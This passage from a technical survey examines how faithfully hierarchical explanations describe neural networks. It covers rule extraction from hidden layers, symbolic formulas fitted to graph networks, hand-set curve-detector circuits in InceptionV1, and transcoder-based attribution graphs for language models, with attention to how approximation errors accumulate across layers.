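Tran and d'Avila Garcez did run a complete chain. As described earlier, each rule adds up the confidences of its literals and passes the rescaled result to the layer above. They trained 155 deep belief networks on MNIST, each with hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 units. The rules' accuracy was on average 15.3% lower than the networks'. This average gap fell to 9.3% when they used the rules' accuracy, instead of the network's, to decide when to slow down and stop training.

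With a single layer, accuracy had barely dropped. A standard classifier correctly identified 98.53% of test digits from the confidences of 500 rules, and 98.55% from the values of the hidden units themselves. The larger loss in the chain suggests that errors build up from layer to layer. But it may also reflect a difference in training, since the classifier learned from the rules' confidences and could compensate for their distortions, while the chain's layers had no chance to adapt to each other.

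Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, found a similar pattern in convolutional networks. When they approximated the filters of several layers with a logic program, they lost information, particularly as they chained together the approximations of more layers.

Newer work evaluates a network's intermediate activations and final outputs separately. *ILLC* (2025) compresses a network layer by layer, merging hidden units into clusters. One measure compares the outputs of the compressed and original networks. Another, structural unfaithfulness, measures how well the merged units preserve the activations of the original hidden units.

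### The objection from distributed representations

The trouble with the third layer fits an objection that Frosst and Hinton (2017) raise to the whole approach in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. They argue that a deep network's knowledge is distributed, meaning that many units together represent something. The effect of any one unit depends on the activity of all the others in its layer, so its role is hard to understand in isolation. They add that a network can make reliable decisions by combining very many weak regularities, some of them accidents of the training data, and that nothing in the network marks which ones are accidental. They conclude that it "seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining decisions through individual hidden units.

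They instead give a flat explanation by training a decision tree to imitate the network, using both the network's predictions and the true labels. At each branching point, the tree multiplies each input pixel by a learned weight and uses the sum to choose a branch. On MNIST, the network was right on 99.21% of test images and the tree on 96.76%. A tree trained on the true labels alone reached 94.45%. The gap was much larger on a dataset of letters, where the tree scored 81% and the group of networks it imitated scored 95.9%.

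The tree is easy to follow because each decision is about the input itself, and a reader can view the weights as an image. But the explanation is long, since a path through eight branching points involves 6,272 weights on pixels. Frosst and Hinton also say that the tree works in a completely different way from the network, so it explains little about how the network reaches its answers.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez test the objection, and their results for the third layer tentatively support it. The short rules in the final layer don't refute it, because Frosst and Hinton accept that the effects of units in the last hidden layer can be understood, and consider the layers in between much harder. But the results also show that the difficulty varies with the activation function and the training method, which one would not expect from a general argument about distributed representations.

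### Rules for the final layer and pictures for its inputs

One response is to use rules only where they work. Odense extracts rules for the final layer and then uses pictures to explain the hidden units that occur in them. In a network that recognises the 40 people in the Olivetti photographs, the rule for person 32 is

- 3-of-{H71, H154, not H228, not H238, not H246}

The rule for person 32 uses five of the 256 hidden units and matches the network on every photograph. If the rule is not satisfied, at least three of the five opposite literals must hold, so the same method can explain why the network did not choose person 32.

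Odense made the pictures with LIME, which blanks out parts of an image to estimate which parts matter most to a chosen output. All five literals were true for one photograph of person 32, and Odense made pictures for three of them. The base of the neck mattered to all three and to the final answer. Parts of the jawline mattered to the hidden units but did not appear in LIME's explanation of the final answer. That explanation did include the area above the right eye, which mattered to none of the three units.

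Some of this mismatch could come from the two literals that Odense did not picture. It could also come from LIME, which tests the network on partly blanked images, because the rule's perfect score applies to ordinary photographs and may not hold for altered ones. Odense also generated images that push each unit as far as possible towards making its literal true. These images had vague outlines of faces and highlighted several regions at once, so the five units still have no clear names.

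Another experiment shows how much a rule's fidelity can depend on the images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that the MNIST network misclassifies them, and replaced the network's final layer with rules. The rules classified 376 of the images correctly, which the researchers present as a possible defence against such attacks. But the rules explain the network poorly on these images, since they disagreed with it on at least 37.6% of them. On ordinary digits, the most accurate rules matched each output unit 99.6% of the time.

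### Combinations of units as variables

If concepts are patterns across many units, the rules could use those patterns as their variables. Odense tried this in a preliminary experiment by applying principal component analysis to a hidden layer and extracting rules about the resulting directions. The autoencoder's final layer, which had no accurate rules before, became much easier to explain. But the final layers of the networks trained on labels became as hard to explain as the autoencoder's had originally been. The other layers hardly changed.

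This mixed result suggests that neither individual units nor principal components are the right variables for every network. The directions in which a layer varies most need not be the ones the next layer uses. Odense proposes learning the combinations of units instead, by repeatedly extracting rules and adjusting the combinations to make those rules more accurate. The thesis does not test this idea, but later researchers have learned features from the activations of language models in other ways.

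A theoretical argument also supports using combinations of units. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that converts a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than any known method for learning such trees from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the network linearly encodes the tree's intermediate computations, meaning that each can be recovered from a weighted sum of units, even if no single unit represents it. Whether a given trained network satisfies this assumption has to be tested empirically.

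### Reading the class from each layer

In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) relate each hidden layer directly to the class. For each layer, they grow a decision tree that predicts the class using only whether each ReLU is on (above zero) or off. The table gives results for MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units. The number of patterns is the number of different on/off combinations among the 55,000 training images.

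| Hidden layer | Patterns | Splits in the tree | Tree's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

In the first layer, almost every image has its own pattern. By the seventh layer, the tree has nine splits, the fewest that can tell ten digits apart, and is about as accurate as the network. Mouton and Davel show what each split does by averaging the training images on each side of it. For example, one unit in the last layer is on only for zeros.

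These trees don't form a hierarchical explanation, because none describes one layer in terms of another. They show that the class becomes easy to read by the middle of the network, but not how the lower layers make it so. They also help explain why final-layer rules can be so short. Training on labels pushes the hidden layers to group images by class, which leaves little for the last step to do. The hidden layers of Odense's autoencoder learned without labels, and its final layer had no accurate rules.

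In narrower networks, the on/off states lose information that the network uses. In the fifth layer of a network with 20 units per layer, Mouton and Davel found four oddly written 5s with the same on/off pattern as 3,221 of the 3s. A tree that receives only the pattern must give all 3,225 images the same label. The network classifies them all correctly, so it must distinguish them by how strongly the units are on.

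## Case studies: networks rebuilt from equations and hand-set weights

Unlike a true-or-false rule, a formula can describe how strongly a unit activates. So some researchers have described parts of a network with equations or simplified weights, and assembled the descriptions into a working replacement. Most of them studied one small network, or one part of a large one, in great detail.

### Fitting equations to one part at a time

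Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, worked with graph networks, which treat the data as a set of objects with links between them. In their simplest experiments, the objects are simulated particles and the network predicts each particle's acceleration:

acceleration of particle i = φᵥ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φₑ(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Here vᵢ lists the mass, charge, position and velocity of particle i. The function φₑ takes a pair of particles and gives a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages to particle i from all the others, and φᵥ turns the sum into a prediction. Both functions are small neural networks. In Newton's physics, φₑ could be the force between two particles and φᵥ could divide the total force by the mass. But the training data contain only accelerations, so the messages could encode something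 else.

After training, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of each function and ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Their program mixed and altered candidate formulas over many rounds and kept those that were accurate for their length. They then replaced each function with its formula and refitted the constants to the original data to stop approximation errors from accumulating.

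Searching for the two formulas separately is much easier than searching for both at once. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, there are 10^18 possible pairs, but two separate searches cover only two billion candidates. The trained network makes separate searches possible by supplying the values of the messages. With only the raw data, nobody could score a candidate for φₑ without also guessing φᵥ.

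The messages also have to be simple enough to fit with an equation. Cranmer and colleagues compared networks whose messages had 100 numbers, networks whose messages had only one number per dimension of the simulation, and networks whose messages had 100 numbers with a penalty that pushed most of those numbers towards zero. The table shows how well a linear combination of the true force components fits the main message components in two-dimensional simulations, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no fit.

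| Force | 100 numbers | 2 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The messages in the unrestricted networks have almost no linear relation to the forces. The penalty fixes this for three of the four forces but does not help at all for charges. Cranmer and colleagues nonetheless describe the penalised messages as the most highly correlated with the forces.

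Even a successful message may not contain the force in its usual form. For springs, one component of the message was, after rounding, (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), where Δx and Δy are the displacements between two particles and r is their distance. This is the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along a slanted axis. The network can use a slanted axis just as well, because φᵥ can undo the rotation after the messages are added.

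For a 1/r² force in three dimensions, the formula was (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)m₂/r³, where m₂ is the mass of the other particle. The true force also depends on the mass of the particle receiving the message, but that mass cancels in the acceleration. The hidden variable is therefore closer to a contribution to the acceleration than to a force.

### A formula for dark matter

In the simulations, Cranmer and colleagues knew which equations to expect. They also tried a problem with no known answer, using 215,854 halos, or clumps of dark matter, from a simulated universe. The task was to predict each halo's overdensity, δ, which measures how much denser its surroundings are than average. The penalty left messages with one informative number, and the search gave two linked formulas:

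- eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)
- δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are fitted constants. The hidden variable eᵢ is a sum over neighbouring halos in which heavier and closer ones count for more. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand and 0.421 for predicting the same value everywhere. A formula that used the halos' speeds instead of their masses had an error of 0.120.

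Cranmer and colleagues then removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1 and repeated the whole procedure. The search found a formula of the same form, which they tested on the halos they had removed.

| | Average error on training halos | Average error on removed halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula did worse than the network on the training halos but much better on the new ones. This is good for cosmology, but it means that the formula describes the network poorly on the new halos, where the two predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average (0.142 − 0.0892). A faithful explanation would have reproduced the network's mistakes. Refitting the constants to the data may also have made the formula less faithful, since it improves the fit to the halos but not necessarily to the network.

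### Networks with a formula on every link

In a graph network, φₑ and φᵥ are still ordinary networks that someone has to approximate. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, have much smaller parts. Each link carries its own learned function of one variable, and each unit only adds up what its links deliver:

hⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Each φⱼᵢ starts as a flexible curve made of short polynomial pieces. After training, the researcher removes links that contribute little and compares each remaining curve with a list of familiar functions, such as squares, sines and logarithms. If a curve looks like a sine, for example, the researcher replaces it with c × sin(ax + b) + d and fits the four constants. Doing this for every remaining link gives a formula for each unit in terms of the layer below, and substituting these formulas into one another gives a formula for the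 output.

For example, units in such a network can't multiply directly, but the network can compute xy with two hidden units, h₁ = x + y and h₂ = x² + y². The output is h₁²/2 − h₂/2, which equals xy. If x and y are always positive, one hidden unit is enough, with h = log x + log y and an output of e^h. Both methods are exact, and the curves on a network's links show which one it uses.

Later tests mostly examined accuracy. Yu, Yu and Wang's *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared Kolmogorov-Arnold networks with ordinary networks that were similar in size or used similar compute. The ordinary networks were generally better at image, audio and language tasks, while Kolmogorov-Arnold networks were better at representing formulas. That advantage seemed to come from the flexible curves, since ordinary networks represented formulas as well or better when their units used the same kind of curve. The case for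 Kolmogorov-Arnold networks as explanations therefore depends on whether their links are readable, and a network that needs hundreds of unfamiliar curves is no easier to read than an ordinary one.

### A formula for a single hidden unit

Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, look for formulas in networks that weren't designed to contain them. This is difficult because a hidden unit may store a familiar quantity in a distorted form. For example, a unit's value might be (x² + v²)³, where x is a particle's position and v its velocity. Apart from constants, x² + v² is the energy of a particle on a spring, but a search for a formula that matches the unit's value would also have to find the cube.

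Their method compares gradients instead. The gradient of a function at a point lists how fast the function changes with each input. At x = 1 and v = 2, the gradient of x² + v² is (2, 4) and that of (x² + v²)³ is (150, 300). The second gradient is longer but points in the same direction. The directions match at every point and for any smooth, increasing distortion, so the search looks for a short formula whose gradients point in the same directions as the unit's.

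Patel and Wetzel tested this on small networks trained to detect whether two inputs belong together, such as two measurements from the same particle's path. To do this well, a network has to compute a quantity that stays constant along the path, such as energy. They recovered the expected quantity in all twelve experiments, including the energy of particles in four different force fields and the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix.

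But knowing the answers helped them somewhat. The search returns a list of formulas of increasing length, and they reported the one that most closely matched the correct expression. They note that this was often the formula where the error dropped most sharply, which someone could find without knowing the answer. In some experiments the network had learned only a polynomial approximation, and they widened the range of the training data until the expected formula appeared.

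These formulas describe a hidden unit in terms of the inputs, so they skip any layers in between. They also leave out the distortion. In the example, the next layer receives the cube of x² + v², so a chain would need a further formula to convert x² + v² into its cube. Finding that formula is much easier, since it involves only one variable.

### Reading a car detector from the weights

Physics supplies short formulas to look for, but there is no known equation for recognizing a car. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead read the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Their explanations, which they call circuits, are sets of features and the weighted links between them. A feature is a unit or a direction across several units.

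In one circuit, a unit about halfway through the network responds to cars, and its main inputs are detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the layer below. Since the network is convolutional, each link is a small grid of weights, one for each position. The grids show that windows raise the car unit's value when they are near the top of the region it covers, and wheels raise it when they are near the bottom. The unit therefore responds to how the parts are arranged as well as which parts are present, so a jumble of the same parts would not have the same effect.

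The explanation covers only one step and leaves the wheel detector unexplained. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) makes this point about car detection and proposes extending such circuits back towards the pixels, but warns that the diagrams could become too large to read. In a philosopher's account of this kind of research, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) replies in effect that every mechanistic explanation has to stop somewhere. In biology, for example, explanations stop at parts that biologists already regard as unproblematic. Wheel detectors may not yet qualify, because it is disputed whether a unit really detects wheels.

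A longer circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. One path responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each path suppresses the other. A later unit responds to either, roughly like a logical "or". Olah and colleagues had expected something cruder, such as a unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

### Units with several meanings

In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a unit just for cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it contain whiskers, fur and shiny metal, which suggests that it isn't responding to a feature that cats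 and cars share.

They suspect that superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units. Suppose one unit turns on for either poodles or cars, and another turns on for either beagles or cars. A unit in the next layer can detect cars by turning on only when both of these units are on. The two units then represent three features, and the car detector fails only when a poodle and a beagle appear in the same picture.

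A hierarchical explanation of this example can still be short and exact, but each of the two units in it has two meanings. The number of possible readings grows quickly. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings. Olah and colleagues regard this as a major challenge for their approach. They suggest either training networks to avoid such units or "unfolding" a trained network into one with a separate unit for each feature.

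In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) did something close to unfolding on the early layers by training sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set. Some polysemantic units separated into features with clearer meanings. A chain built on such features has more readable variables, but each layer's description also includes the approximation error.

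### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

The most thorough case study concerns ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves:

1. Images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible contain curves.
2. The photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle.
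3. It responds to artificial curves at that angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When a curve rotates, one unit's response fades and that of the next unit rises.
5. The weights from earlier layers amount to a sensible method for detecting curves.
6. Later units that use the curve detectors respond to curved things, such as circles and spirals.
7. A network with weights set by hand, following that method, behaves similarly.

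The first four tests concern what a unit responds to, so they would work equally well for an explanation that doesn't relate layers to each other. The last three test how the unit connects to units in other layers. Olah and colleagues concede that all seven together can't rule out a rare second kind of image that also activates the units.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the seventh test in detail. The first layer of InceptionV1 detects edges at various angles. Later layers combine these edge detectors into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and detectors for simple curves, and finally into the ten curve units. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape the unit detects. A curve unit, for example, receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors placed along its own curve and facing the same way, and negative weights from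 those facing the opposite way.

Olah first built a network on these principles, choosing the weights without copying them from InceptionV1, and Cammarata expanded it. This stretch of the network has about 50,000 weights, far too many to choose one by one. But most units are rotated copies of one another, so describing one also covers its copies, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

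Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of curve units on artificial curves of many radii and orientations. The hand-set units gave approximately the same responses as the originals, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. Olah and colleagues had found many small weights whose purpose they didn't understand, some of which may account for this difference.

The rebuilt network runs from pixels to curves, so the comparison is an end-to-end test. But the explanation should work best on images of artificial curves. A harder test is to put the hand-set units inside InceptionV1 and measure how well it then classifies photographs, because photographs contain the colours and textures that the explanation leaves out.

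### Were the ten units the right variables?

Gorton later used newer tools to find more curve detectors, which filled gaps between the orientations of the known ones. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the original units and Gorton's features split up a single continuous variable, the curve's orientation. Its method groups directions into blocks, and a single block covers every orientation from 0° to 360°.

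Trigonometry shows why the two accounts are compatible. A layer can represent an angle θ with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A unit tuned to the angle a can compute cos θ cos a + sin θ sin a, which equals cos(θ − a) and is largest when θ is a. Subtracting a threshold makes the unit respond only when θ is near a. Ten units with ten values of a then look like ten separate detectors, although all depend on the same two numbers. *Structuring Sparsity* also found components that repeat every 180°, as cos 2θ does, which explains why some of the network's curve units respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

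The hand-set weights are still a good description of how the ten units work, but a chain that uses orientation as its variable could replace the ten descriptions with one. The chain would also have to cover the units' thresholds, since later layers receive the units' values rather than the angle.

### CHAIN: from deep concepts to shallow ones

Reading weights by hand takes a long time. Wang, Cui and Wang (2020), in *CHAIN*, automate the step from one layer's concepts to those of a lower layer. They use a collection of images with labels for colours, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and match these five kinds of concept to five layers, with colours lowest and scenes highest. The method has three stages:

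1. For each concept, find a weighted sum of units in the matching layer that predicts whether the concept is present. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero.
2. Take an image and switch off various sets of units in a lower layer. Record how the deep concept's value changes, and fit it with a weighted sum of the lower units.
3. Use the weights from the first stage to express the important lower units as concepts, and repeat one layer further down.

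The first stage lets a concept involve several units and a unit contribute to several concepts, so it doesn't require each unit to have a single meaning. The second stage intervenes on the network instead of relying on correlations.

However, a weighted sum can hide how the lower units combine. Suppose one concept has the value 1 when units a and b are both on, and another has the value 0.5 when at least one of them is on. If all four on/off combinations count equally and there is no penalty, the best weighted sum is a/3 + b/3 for both concepts, so an "and" and an "or" get the same explanation. The fit also averages each unit's values over the whole image, so it can show that wheels contributed to the car concept but not that they had to be at the bottom.

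Wang and colleagues fit the second stage around one image at a time, so each result explains a single decision, but they also combine results for a whole class. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) continue this line of work in *Granular Concept Circuits*, without a fixed list of concepts. They trace circuits for a given image by measuring how sensitive units are to units in earlier layers, though someone still has to work out what each circuit represents. In one example, they find 20 circuits in an image classifier.

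### From a chosen part to a whole network

A successful case study shows that one part of one network has a short hierarchical explanation, which refutes the claim that hidden units never have understandable roles. It doesn't show that the other parts have one, and researchers usually chose their examples because they looked promising. Olah and colleagues believe from long experience that most units or directions are understandable, but *Curve Detectors*, the first article on the ten curve units, acknowledges that not every unit is meaningful.

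In the experiments of Cranmer and colleagues, the unrestricted networks learned to predict the same accelerations as the restricted ones, but their main message components were almost unrelated to the forces. Someone who had studied only the networks with short messages might have wrongly concluded that graph networks in general learn forces.

Finding the same circuit in other networks partly answers the charge of selective choice. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in several other convolutional networks, though they call this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar circuit in a transformer, where line detectors feed a curve detector, which combines with more line detectors to form a more complex curve detector. These findings make it less likely that the original circuit was a fluke, but they are weak evidence about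 units in the middle and upper layers, because curves are simple and useful in almost any picture.

Another way to avoid selective choice is to study every case of a kind. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a method for extracting a circuit for each of the 1,000 categories of AlexNet, an older image classifier. The method scores every connection by how much it contributes to a category's output and removes those with the lowest scores, aiming to find the smallest circuit that still does the original job. Even a very small circuit may not be understandable, however, because the method doesn't describe the connections it keeps.

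Researchers could combine the two approaches by drawing units at random and studying each as closely as the curve detectors were studied. If more than 10% of a network's units had no good description, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. Thirty successes would therefore support a claim about most of the network, which even many more hand-picked successes could not. The researchers would have to define a good description in advance, count the failures, and run the descriptions together to measure the end-to-end error.

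## Measurements on language models

A large language model has too many units for anyone to study them all by hand, so researchers train a second, more readable model to imitate parts of it. They then describe the original model's computation in terms of the second model's features and measure how much the two models differ.

A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector, so the vector that reaches layer 10 is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that layers 1 to 9 have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layer 10 can use a result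 from layer 2 directly, a hierarchical explanation of a transformer explains each layer in terms of all earlier layers, not just the one below.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many units in language models have several meanings, like those in InceptionV1, so most researchers use learned features instead of units as their variables. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to split InceptionV1's activations into a few active features, also work on language models.

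A sparse autoencoder shows what a layer's activations contain, but not how the next MLP transforms them. Features before the MLP affect features after it through the MLP's units, so one feature's effect on another depends on what else is active.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP's computation, predicting the MLP's output from its input. Each feature t has a list of input weights, eₜ, and a list of output weights, dₜ. Like an ordinary unit, the feature computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the entries of the residual stream. Its activation, aₜ, equals this sum if the sum is above the feature's threshold, and is zero otherwise. The predicted output is the sum of aₜ × dₜ over all the features.

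Because the residual stream is a sum, each feature's input splits into separate contributions. Leaving attention aside, the input to feature t is

hₜ = eₜ · x₀ + Σₛ aₛ(dₛ · eₜ) + Σₖ eₜ · εₖ

Here x₀ is the token's initial vector, s runs over all features in earlier layers, and εₖ is the part of layer k's MLP output that its transcoder does not reproduce. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. Because dₛ · eₜ is the same for every input, it works like the weight of a link between two units.

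Suppose the initial vector contributes 0.4 and the errors contribute 0.3. Two earlier features have activations of 2 and 5, and their links to t have weights of 0.9 and −0.1. The total is 0.4 + 1.8 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0. If the threshold is 1.8, the total exceeds it and t's activation is 2.0. Without the errors, the total would be 1.7, which is below the threshold, so the activation would be zero. A small error in the lower layers can therefore switch a feature off, just as a small change in a value near a split can flip a literal in a chain of rules.

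### From a prompt to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses these sums to draw attribution graphs, each explaining how a model predicted the next token for one prompt. The paper studies two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input at one layer, as before, but has separate output weights for the MLP in that layer and in every later layer. The predicted MLP output in layer 5 is therefore a sum over features from layers 1 to 5. These cross-layer outputs shorten the graphs because transformers often amplify the same information in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced that path with features in layer 1.

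Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention layers. Its outputs often differ from the original's, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model with two changes:

- They add an error term to each MLP's predicted output, equal to the difference between the true output on this prompt and the prediction.
- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier one, at their values in the original model. They do the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream.

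With the attention patterns fixed, attention only passes on weighted combinations of vectors, so the formula for hₜ still holds, with additional contributions from earlier tokens. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is s's activation times the total weight of all the direct routes from s to t.

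Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. They then compute a completeness score, the share of the remaining nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than from errors or removed nodes. The score gives influential nodes more weight. The table shows the trade-off between pruning and completeness for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym.

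| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. For example, another acronym prompt activates three features for the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters on that prompt.

### Adding 36 and 59

One of the published graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Features on the two numbers represent their last digits, their exact values and their approximate sizes. At the equals sign, this information follows parallel paths:

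- The last digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates features for "the sum ends in 5".
- The approximate sizes activate features for pairs of sizes, which activate a feature for "the sum is about 92".
- Together, these activate features for "the sum ends in 95", which raise the probability of the output 95.

The features for pairs of digits are a necessary step. Suppose a single feature detected a sum of 5 directly from features for the two numbers. Each number would contribute separately to the feature's input. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, the input for 1+3 or 2+4 must exceed it too, although neither sum is 5. The same argument shows that a single threshold unit can't compute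 XOR.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features inside the original model. When they set the features for a last digit of 6 to the negative of their usual values, the last-digit path collapsed, but the size path stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. But the same test on the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the two separate paths than for the exact digits.

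For addition, the researchers could also record every feature's value on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, an exhaustive check that is impossible for most behaviours. This exposed mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 usually followed it. Labels for features about harmful requests could easily contain similar mistakes, and nobody can list all the cases to check them.

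### Why the graph is exact on its own prompt

On the prompt it was built for, a local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, because its error terms make up any difference. If an MLP's true output is y and the transcoder's prediction is p, the error term is y − p, and p + (y − p) = y whatever p is. The match is therefore not evidence for the features. A transcoder with random weights would also give an exact graph, and so would one with no features, although its graph would contain only tokens, errors and outputs.

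*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the exact match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. A new prompt needs new error terms, and calculating them requires running the original model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to models that process images as well as text, and calculates the error nodes from the original model's stored MLP outputs.

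Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows how the missing part of the computation affected later features, but not what caused it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user writes a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the features behind the refusal back to the words that triggered them.

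The replacement score is a better measure of how much a graph explains. If we trace the output's inputs backwards, in proportion to their strength, until every path ends at a token or an error node, the score is the share that ends at tokens. In one example from the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder's graph scores 0.61 and the graph from ordinary transcoders scores 0.37, although their completeness scores are almost the same (0.80 and 0.78).

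Path length can explain most of this gap. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features and tokens, a path with n steps avoids errors with probability 0.8ⁿ. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Combining these lengths with the two completeness scores gives 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the actual scores. The calculation is rough because the figures come from two prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer graph scores higher because its paths are shorter, not because each step is more accurate.

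The graphs also leave out the reasons for the attention patterns. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention found that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt", which is the interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

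### From one prompt to every prompt

The rules extracted in earlier sections apply to every input, whereas an attribution graph explains a single input. The fixed weights dₛ · eₜ don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could provide a general description. But when Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest links of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the linked features had no clear connection to games.

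They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so almost any two are linked, even if they are never active together. Links of that kind don't affect the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Weighting each link by how often its two features are active together removed many of the links between unrelated features. But it also hides links through which one feature reliably suppresses another, because the two are rarely active together.

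Restricting the analysis to one task worked better. Most links among the features active on addition problems made sense. For example, features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both fed into features for a sum ending in 5. This comes closer to a hierarchical explanation of a whole behaviour, but it covers only direct links through the residual stream, not those that pass through attention.

### How errors build up

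Replacing a single part of a model usually makes its predictions only slightly worse. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports the effect of replacing the output weights of the layer 8 MLP with a transcoder in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 0.0005 with a small transcoder and by 0.001 with a larger one. Replacing a whole MLP raised the loss by 0.0035, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 0.997 on average.

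Replacing every MLP is much more damaging. When the best cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had picked prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. Small errors in each layer could produce this result. If replacing each of the model's 17 MLPs had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, the answer would stay the same only 0.96^17 ≈ 50% of the time.

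The errors vary by layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. With ten active features per layer for each token, the transcoder left unexplained about 5% to 12% of the variance in the MLP outputs of the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. The final layer was also the easiest to describe in two of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's digit classifiers.

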